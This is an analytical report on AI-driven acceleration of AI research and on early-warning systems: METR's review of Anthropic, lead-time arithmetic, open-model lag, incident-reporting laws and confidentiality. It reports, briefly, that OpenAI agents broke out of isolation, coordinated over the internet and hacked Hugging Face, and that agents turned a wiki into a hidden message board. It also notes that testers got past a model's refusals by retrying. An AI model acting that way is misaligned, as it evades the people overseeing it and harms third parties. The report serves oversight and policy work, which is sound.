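Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the key evidence. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts as missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is plausible, since rivals would value a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace. The redacted evidence might be inconclusive even if published, because METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

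METR's independence also had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

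The public figures are good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but they don't establish that its pace has doubled. They are even weaker evidence of how much of the increase is due to AI, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for that.

### Nine months of warnings about one threshold

Anthropic's early-warning threshold is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 measures the doubling against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, not to growth in computation or other inputs.

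| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's risk report puts the risk of catastrophe from automated research at very low |
| July | The revised policy takes effect |
| August | Anthropic's next report says AI is speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Late September | Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 |
| Early November | A securities filing says Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
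| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it |
| 10 November | An amended filing says Anthropic has met the threshold |

METR reviewed the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report drew on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way they were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More importantly, METR thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that appeared after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests.

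Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. Its public version stated that the speedup factor was below two, but left out some of the company's doubts. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

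The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show which side of the threshold the company is on. The wording still mattered, because readers of the August report could take "below two" as an all-clear, much as New Zealand did with the first magnitude estimate for the earthquake off Kamchatka.

The amended filing came on 10 November, 118 days after 15 July, and did not rest on what Anthropic had observed from current models. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company and its critics therefore still disagreed about whether the acceleration had already reached a factor of two, but the policy's "observe or expect" wording meant that the warning could be triggered without resolving that disagreement.

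### How the measures compare

| Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff polls at Anthropic | 12 times as fast at their own work | People misjudge how much time AI saves |
| Code output at Anthropic | 8 times as much per day | More code may not mean more good ideas |
| Tasks given to AI agents at OpenAI | 46% success on tasks of two to four hours | Staff choose which tasks to hand over |
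| METR's randomised test of two models | 1.8 times as fast with the newer one | One task, with a result that is easy to measure |
| Anthropic's capabilities index | 1.9 times the earlier pace | Doesn't show the cause |

The polls are the weakest evidence. Anthropic's staff voted with emoji reactions in an internal chat, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR (2025) found in a randomised trial in early 2025 that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it was making them faster. The 95% interval was 2% to 39% longer, so AI probably slowed them down.

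Today's models are much better than those used in the 2025 trial, so its results are weak evidence of how much AI helps now. METR (2026) thought it likely that developers were getting more of a speed-up by early 2026, but its follow-up experiment could not reliably measure how much. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. It also struggled to measure how long a task took when a developer had several AI agents working at once. The 2025 trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

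A large speed-up on some tasks can also leave the whole job only modestly faster. If AI does half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and doesn't help with the other half, the researcher finishes everything 1.8 times as fast. Staff thinking only of the first half would honestly report a 12-fold speed-up.

Code output can be counted rather than estimated from impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. If researchers once spent half their time coding, and every line still required the same amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their code output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers can use extra code to replace some of the other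 work, for example by running an experiment instead of arguing about whether it would succeed.

But this reasoning assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. One reader of Kwa's note replied that teams could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Quality is also a concern, because in METR's 2025 work an AI agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

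*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed the real research tasks they were given without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

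METR's 27-hour time horizon is also the task length at which agents succeed about half the time, but OpenAI's agents reached that success rate only on tasks about a ninth as long. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that benchmarks overstate how much agents can do in a real research group. The growth at OpenAI is still striking. It may understate the agents' improvement if staff gave them harder tasks as they got better, or overstate it if staff learned which tasks not to give them.

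OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Heavy use suggests researchers value the help, but it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out four months later, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Random assignment makes it much less likely that this difference arose because stronger researchers chose the better model. But the pilot compared two AI models, so it can't show how much faster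 either group was than people without AI. It also covered only one task and didn't count time when nobody was actively working, such as while waiting for a run to finish.

Index scores are closest to what a warning system needs because they measure improvement in finished models, but they rise for many reasons. Epoch AI linked an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, not to AI's help with research. The best evidence would combine a faster index trend with records of what researchers did differently. METR saw roughly this combination inside Anthropic but could not publish it.

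The figures in the table tend to shrink as the measures get closer to finished models, from 12 for staff impressions and 8 for code to 1.9 for the index. The simple model predicts this pattern if AI speeds up coding more than the rest of research and computation limits how many experiments researchers can run.

### From faster research to runaway progress

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months. Cotra argues that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The argument has several premises, with weaker evidence for the later ones.

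Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and infers that AI has made researchers about ten times as productive. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so their rate of improvement must have more than doubled for the total to double. If algorithms and training computation used to contribute equally, and computation kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. In the simple model, squaring this range gives four to nine times the labour. Researchers have also used up easy improvements faster than before, which raises the estimate to around ten.

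Cotra notes that her own figure is close to the 12 from Anthropic's polls. The agreement adds little, because the polls are such weak evidence and her figure is very uncertain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up AI caused. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computation for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a model close to Cotra's:

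software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computation^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI's direct contribution. The estimated increase in labour needed to triple algorithmic progress also falls from ninefold to threefold, because the other input triples too.

METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but not in computation for experiments. The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is the assumption that Anthropic could expand the two inputs together. To do so, the company would have had to buy more chips or divert them from training and paying customers, and public data don't show whether it did.

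For the acceleration to compound, better models must also keep adding to research labour. Cotra points out that even maintaining the faster pace requires this, because problems are getting harder while the human workforce grows only at about its old rate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the recent evidence that better models add labour is fairly strong, because a moderate rise in the capabilities index brought a large rise in useful labour. That conclusion depends on METR being right about how much AI contributed.

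A shortage of computation for experiments could still stop the loop. Davidson argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strictest version of this objection, which says that extra labour is almost worthless without extra computation. But if Tadepalli is right and experiment computation also grew faster, the doubling is much weaker evidence against a shortage. Davidson accepts that shortages could appear later, and that some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

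The remaining premise is that harder problems won't absorb the extra effort. Davidson sees slight evidence for this in reinforcement learning, which brought faster progress without a matching increase in research effort. But reinforcement learning may have been a one-off opportunity, and nobody knows whether researchers will find another.

Forecasters changed their views by very different amounts. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised, since staff at the companies had long been saying much the same. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on AI's role in its research and projected that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

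Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Separating these two claims helps in planning a warning system, because full automation could arrive soon even if progress didn't keep accelerating afterward. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without compounding.

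## Calculating how much warning remains

If AI progress becomes two or three times faster, as Davidson expects after full automation, existing alarms will give less warning than their designers planned for.

### From the alarm to the danger level

Suppose the time horizon stands at the alarm level A today and doubles every d months. After t months it will be:

horizon = A × 2^(t/d)

It reaches the danger level D when 2^(t/d) equals D/A. Solving for t gives the lead time:

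lead time = d × log₂(D/A)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two levels, so the formula multiplies that number by the time each doubling takes.

In an invented example, the alarm is set at 27 hours, the longest horizon Kinniment and colleagues found among public models, and the danger level is set at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The danger level is 5.9 times the alarm level, or 2.57 doublings away. At the present doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach the danger level 9.2 months after the alarm. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, they would reach it in 4.6 months.

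Several delays come out of that time before anyone can act:

| Months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| Wait for the next test | −3 | −3 |
| Report the result | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Confirm it | −1 | −1 |
| Decide what to do | −1 | −1 |
| **Left for action** | **2.7** | **−1.9** |

In the second case, the decision comes 1.9 months after models reach the danger level. Halving the doubling time halves the lead time, but the delays stay at 6.5 months. With those delays, the decision comes too late if the doubling time is below about 2.5 months.

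Even 2.7 months may not be enough, since a protective measure that takes four months to carry out would be finished 1.3 months too late. However, three months is the longest wait for a quarterly test. The average wait is 1.5 months, which would leave 4.2 months of warning in the slower case and −0.4 months in the faster one.

The reporting delay is realistic. METR publishes a time horizon only once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. It added seven models to its list between February and May 2026. Their time horizons appeared 15 to 77 days after release, with a median of 36 days. The release dates come from Epoch AI, but for Claude Mythos Preview the count starts at its announcement. These delays include the time spent testing.

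### Accelerating growth and sudden jumps

If progress keeps accelerating, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose each takes a fraction r of the previous one's time. For n doublings:

lead time = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (r = 0.9), the lead time in the example falls from 9.2 months to 8.5. If each takes 20% less, it falls to 7.8 months. The lead time changes little because only two and a half doublings remain, but in the 20% case the time left for action drops from 2.7 months to 1.3.

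Past data don't show conclusively whether growth is accelerating in this way. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted time horizons much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity on a fixed date. Epoch AI later found that several accelerating curves fitted each of the three measures that had sped up, so it couldn't determine a growth rate.

A one-step jump shortens the lead time more. If the horizon jumps by a factor J just after the alarm, the lead time shrinks by d × log₂(J) months. A doubling therefore shortens it by 3.6 months, which reduces the time left for action from 2.7 months to −0.9.

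Jumps smaller than that have already happened. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, which Cotra notes came out only 2.5 months later, had one of about 12 hours. At the present pace, the horizon would have grown to about eight hours in that time. The rest of the increase equaled two months of progress, and a jump of that size would cut the time left in the example to three weeks. Mythos was a bigger jump, about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. If a model jumps from below 27 hours to above 160, there is no lead time.

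### Why a range is better than one figure

Nobody knows exactly where the danger level is. If the true level were 80 hours instead of 160, models would reach it one doubling sooner. The table combines different possible danger levels with three doubling times. The slowest, seven months, is the long-run pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to this pace in 2026 or 2027 because developers could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. The November figures show no such slowdown yet.

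| Months left for action | Danger at 80 hours | Danger at 160 hours | Danger at 320 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 1.8 months | −3.7 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | −0.9 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 4.5 | 11.5 | 18.5 |

The nine results average 4.1 months, but four of them are negative. The average isn't a forecast, because the cases aren't equally likely. It can also mislead, since a spare year in a slow case doesn't help people in a fast one. Someone who knows the range can ask which measures would still work near the bottom of it.

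Measurement error adds more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for people's failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A measured horizon of 27 hours would then become 35 to 40 hours, and the time left in the main example would fall to between 0.7 and 1.5 months. Such an error cancels out if it affects the alarm and danger levels equally, because only their ratio matters, but not if experts set the danger level by thinking about real attacks.

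The amount of computation allowed in the test can matter even more. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study in which the hacking time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the model could use ten million tokens instead of two million. If attackers used five times as many tokens as testers, that difference would use up 6.3 of the 9.2 months of warning.

Real forecasts spread out in a similar way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Their methods gave central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, leaving anywhere from three months to more than a year and a half. Their earlier ranges had also been too narrow. They now infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by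 a factor of 1.7 in November, but less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this a chance of under 4%.

### How much time each remedy buys

The same example shows what a warning system gains from different improvements.

| Change | Months left, doubling every 3.6 months | Months left, doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | −1.9 |
| Test every month instead of every three | 4.7 | 0.1 |
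| Halve the alarm level to 13.5 hours | 6.3 | −0.1 |
| Decide in a week instead of a month | 3.5 | −1.1 |
| All three | 9.1 | 2.7 |

Halving the alarm level adds one doubling time of warning, so it helps less when progress is fast. Cutting a delay adds the same number of months at any speed. The lower alarm is therefore the best single change in the slower case, while monthly testing is slightly better in the faster one.

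Each change has a drawback. METR needs at least one to two weeks per evaluation, so testing even one developer's models monthly would take up a quarter to half of a team's time. Setting the alarm at a lower level produces more false alarms, and public models have already passed 13.5 hours, so it's too late to set one at that level. Faster decisions cost less money, but they leave officials less time to discover that a reading was wrong.

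### Does slow adoption add time?

The formula gives the time until a model can do something dangerous, but harm may come much later. In the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. If adoption took two years, the 2.7 months in the earlier example would become almost 27.

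For broad economic effects, the argument has good support. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Naam compared benchmark results with work inside OpenAI and Google and found that, for the same models, benchmark-based horizons at 80% success were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. Even if the horizon on real work doubled every 3.6 months, it would take about a year and a half to reach today's benchmark figure. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

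Some evidence suggests that AI could spread faster. It needs no new factories or wiring in the customer's office, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that they still understate AI's impact. But after getting access to a model, a law firm, for example, still has to check the output, retrain staff and decide who is liable for mistakes, so a lag of years for the whole economy remains plausible.

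Adoption is much faster inside a developer. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos six weeks before the public heard of it, and METR's assessment suggests that AI was already changing the pace of research there. If harm starts inside the company, an alarm triggered by public release would come six weeks late, which in the example would cut the 2.7 months to about 1.4.

Misuse doesn't require broad adoption either, because a few capable people can do a lot of damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. The result shows that such attacks are cheap, but because researchers produced them, it doesn't show that they are common.

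Slow adoption can even make misuse worse, because defenders have to adopt new defences too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement about how much this matters. Clem Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue is right about defences that can be installed centrally, such as an email provider's filter, but a hospital with old equipment may have to replace it one machine at a time.

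### How long before open models catch up

For attackers who have to wait for open weights, the lag behind the frontier adds to the warning time, and AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders. Little protection remained after the lag in AISI's tests, where DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks but the testers got around this by trying again a few times.

Estimates of the gap depend on what researchers measure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data, while *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of which had private questions.

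| Ability measured | Source | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General, at release of four leading models since 2024 | Raschka | 71 to 175 days |
| General, average from January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Time horizon | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
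| Hacking, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

The highest-scoring open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. That figure probably understates how long defenders have to prepare for hacking. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but it did much worse on hacking. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. Open models also lag further on private benchmarks, which suggests that some of them do better on familiar tests than on new ones.

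All these lags start at a closed model's public release. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so defenders with early access could have longer to prepare.

If an attack in the example needed open weights, a lag of four to seven months would extend the time left for action from 2.7 months to between 6.7 and 9.7. But if progress doubles in speed, open developers may stay the same number of doublings behind, which would halve the lag to 2 to 3.5 months. The 1.9-month shortfall in the faster case would then become a surplus of three days to seven weeks. A jump that depends on a closely guarded method could take longer to copy. AISI also cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

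## Getting the signal from developers to those who must act

The people who have to act on a warning sign may not hear about it until months after a developer first sees it, which leaves them less time to act. In the meantime, the developer's staff may be using the model.

Unreleased models can already do harm. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes an example from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a group of agents with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents ran an internal research model. They were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face. Anyone tracking only released models would have had no score for the main model involved.

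### How far public trends lag behind

Suppose developers use each new model internally for three months before release, and METR publishes its time horizon 36 days after release, the median delay in the spring. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best internal model's horizon is about 2.2 times as long as the public figure when METR publishes it. A published horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an internal one of about 60 hours.

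If developers delay releasing their models by a growing amount, the public trend flattens, though a constant delay doesn't change its slope. If they held models back for one month at the start of a year and four months at the end, outsiders would see nine months of progress in twelve, so progress would look a quarter slower than it was. If the developers then released everything they had, outsiders would see a jump even though none had happened inside the companies.

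### Who learns what, and when

The public learns of warning signs mostly from developers' own risk reports. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that readers could not see, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's review offered useful criticism of the report's section on automated research, but it came out on 8 May, 92 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the section covered. Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Mythos, a month before the review.

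Government institutes sometimes get access to models before they are announced, as government organisations did with Anthropic's Mythos. But an institute may not share what it learns. In February, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that AI progress in hacking had sped up, but it kept the estimate internal at first, so software companies could not use it to prepare.

Outside evaluators now see much more than they used to. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read the models' written reasoning. Each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could publish, but none had editorial control.

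The terms of outside review vary from one project to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". For the November assessment of research speed, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether those conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

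All this access depends on the companies' consent. On 29 September, the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The auditors' findings go to the company's own board, which doesn't help a hospital or a power company that needs to prepare.

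Staff can pass on information that their employer would rather keep quiet. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and that the company apparently knew for many months before disclosing it. In January 2025, METR had called for much stronger whistleblower protections in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

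California's frontier AI law forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. These protections are poorly suited to early warning, because an engineer who notices that models are improving twice as fast as expected may have seen neither a specific danger nor a breach. California's special protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, which may exclude the people who train the models.

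### The legal duties in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

| | California | New York | European Union |
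|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| What developers disclose without an incident | Safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework, reports on models | Notice of very large models, a risk report on each model |
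| Internal use | Covered | Incidents count even if the model is unreleased | Mostly limited to models headed for the EU market |

New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the most extensive duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine would therefore cost any of these developers at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Illinois has passed a similar law, which also takes effect in 2027.

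For early warning, which events must be reported matters more than the reporting deadlines, which differ by days. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists loss of control of a model and theft of its weights among the reportable incidents, but only if they result in death or bodily injury. The hack of Hugging Face would not qualify on either ground unless it had hurt someone. California also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls as a reportable incident, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

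A developer whose new model can suddenly break into most company networks may have no incident to report, because the duty to report starts only after harm has happened. The report therefore comes too late to warn the first victims, but it can still warn others.

A few duties apply earlier. Large developers in California must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for 42 days before the company announced it. A randomly timed quarterly deadline would have had a 46% chance of falling in that window, so the state would more likely than not have learned about the model when the public did.

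The EU has the earliest signal of the three. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will use more than 10²⁵ operations in training, which can be before training finishes. But frontier models now routinely exceed that level, so the Commission learns only that a large model is coming, not what it will be able to do. Developers who follow the code, which Meta declined to sign in 2025, also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally by the time it reaches the market.

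AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument for making developers publish their commitments and stick to them. For a warning system to work, developers must also be required to report an unexpected rise in capability within days of measuring it, and none of the three laws clearly requires this.

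### Where the signal can get lost

Some of the offices that will receive the reports are very new. New York's office appointed its first full-time employee, a lawyer from the private sector, in September 2026 (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*). A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review developers' safety frameworks, and the state plans to draw on more than 80 researchers. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). These steps are sensible, but a team that has never handled a real report will need longer to judge its first one, which leaves less time to act on it.

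Reports may also stay within the state that receives them. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, which should make developers more candid but also means that a bank in Chicago can't look them up. Narayan proposes that New York share them with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which would need no new legislation. According to 張, the United States had no federal law setting general rules for private AI systems as of 4 November, so a state has no obvious national body to warn.

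The route between countries is even less certain. Governments must notify the World Health Organization of a dangerous outbreak within a day of assessing it, but no treaty gives them a similar duty for AI. British and American testers evaluated Kimi K3 together and could presumably call each other about an urgent result. A government without such a partner would probably find out from the press.

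Even in the United States, legislators have been slow to get the facts. Senators held a hearing on AI agent attacks on 30 September, at least two months after the Hugging Face hack. METR's president told them that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### The case for confidentiality

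Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic argues that some information would help malicious actors and that other details, such as how it trains models and how much computation it uses, are commercially sensitive. If a disclosure let a rival copy the method behind a jump, it would speed up the progress it was meant to warn about.

Sharing secrets with outsiders also gives attackers more places to steal them from. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later searched METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds evidence from several leading developers is an obvious target.

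PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises METR's proposal that developers share more about training and about the abilities of internal models, including ones they never release. Developers could share the most sensitive information only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR has also published a proposal for informing the public about the risk of losing control of frontier AI.

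METR acknowledges that disclosure duties could discourage developers from looking for risks. A company that must report every dangerous ability it finds can avoid bad news by testing less. Governments could reduce this problem by specifying which tests developers run and when, so that a missing result would prompt questions.

Confidential reports to government would address much of the companies' objection. Chan and colleagues consider four of their metrics for research automation promising for this purpose: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts oversight, how computing power is divided, and the share of research spending that goes to capital such as chips. Publishing only industry-wide totals would protect individual companies, but it can hide a jump at one of them. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace, the industry average would rise by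 only 20%. The government would therefore need to see each company's figures, even if it published only the total.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that private access is enough. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against agreed rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An outside evaluator must therefore rely partly on judgement, and other researchers can't challenge that judgement or develop better standards without seeing the evidence. Cotra's argument is stronger for this kind of risk than for hacking, where a second team can repeat the test.

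Companies have a much better case for keeping methods secret than for keeping results secret. A rival learns little about how to build a model from its score on a hacking test, although knowing that such a score is possible may encourage the rival to try. But methods and results aren't always easy to separate. METR found that it could not clearly describe some of Anthropic's redactions without giving away sensitive information.

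### What a useful notice contains

A notice to officials can be short. The example below shows what Anthropic might have sent in mid-March 2026 if it had its Firefox results by then. The figures in the first two rows are real, and the rest is invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser, in several hundred attempts |
| Change | 181 successes, against 2 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
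| Confidence | High for this browser; low for well-defended networks, which we have barely tested |
| Expected next level | Other developers may match this in two to six months |
| Actions already taken | We have limited access to selected companies and are reporting flaws to maintainers |

Officials need to be able to compare the measure with earlier results, so the developer should run the same test on the new model and the previous one. A statement like "Our new model is much better at hacking" would not help an official decide whether to call in extra staff over the weekend.

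Developers should state their confidence as a range and give the main reasons it could be wrong. Anthropic left some of its doubts about the research speed-up out of the public version of its August risk report. An official who read only that version could have delayed preparations that the private version would have justified.

The expected next level is the hardest part to write and the most useful, because the recipient needs it to estimate the lead time. In this example, a recipient that needs three months to patch its systems would see that it might not finish before a rival releases a similar model, and could patch the most exposed ones first. The developer will often be wrong about the next level, but it has seen more of the evidence than anyone else.

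The developer's notice should list the actions already taken so that agencies don't duplicate work. If the developer has restricted the model, for example, officials can concentrate on helping maintainers fix flaws. The notice should also give the date of the first sign and name the other recipients, so that each one knows how much time has passed and whom to call.

None of this requires the developer to reveal how it trained the model. Cybersecurity shares fell the day after the Mythos leak, so the notice would still be sensitive, and officials who received one would need rules against trading on it.

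## Deciding in advance what each warning triggers

Officials who receive a clear notice still have to decide what to do, a step that takes a month in the earlier calculation of warning time. They can save most of that month by deciding beforehand how much evidence justifies each measure.

### When a measure is worth its cost

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this, which goes back to the early twentieth century according to *Predictability and economic value*. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe someone who can pay a cost C for protection or risk a loss L. Protection is worth buying when the expected loss is larger than the cost:

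p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose a developer can limit a new model to vetted users for two months at a cost of 1 unit, and this would avert a loss of 20 units if the model proved dangerous. The developer should limit access if p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 1/20, or 5%.

L is only the part of the damage that the measure would avert. If attackers could still do half the harm with other models, the limits would avert a loss of only 10, and the trigger would rise to 10%.

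| Measure (invented figures) | Cost | Loss averted | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring in extra testers for a month | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
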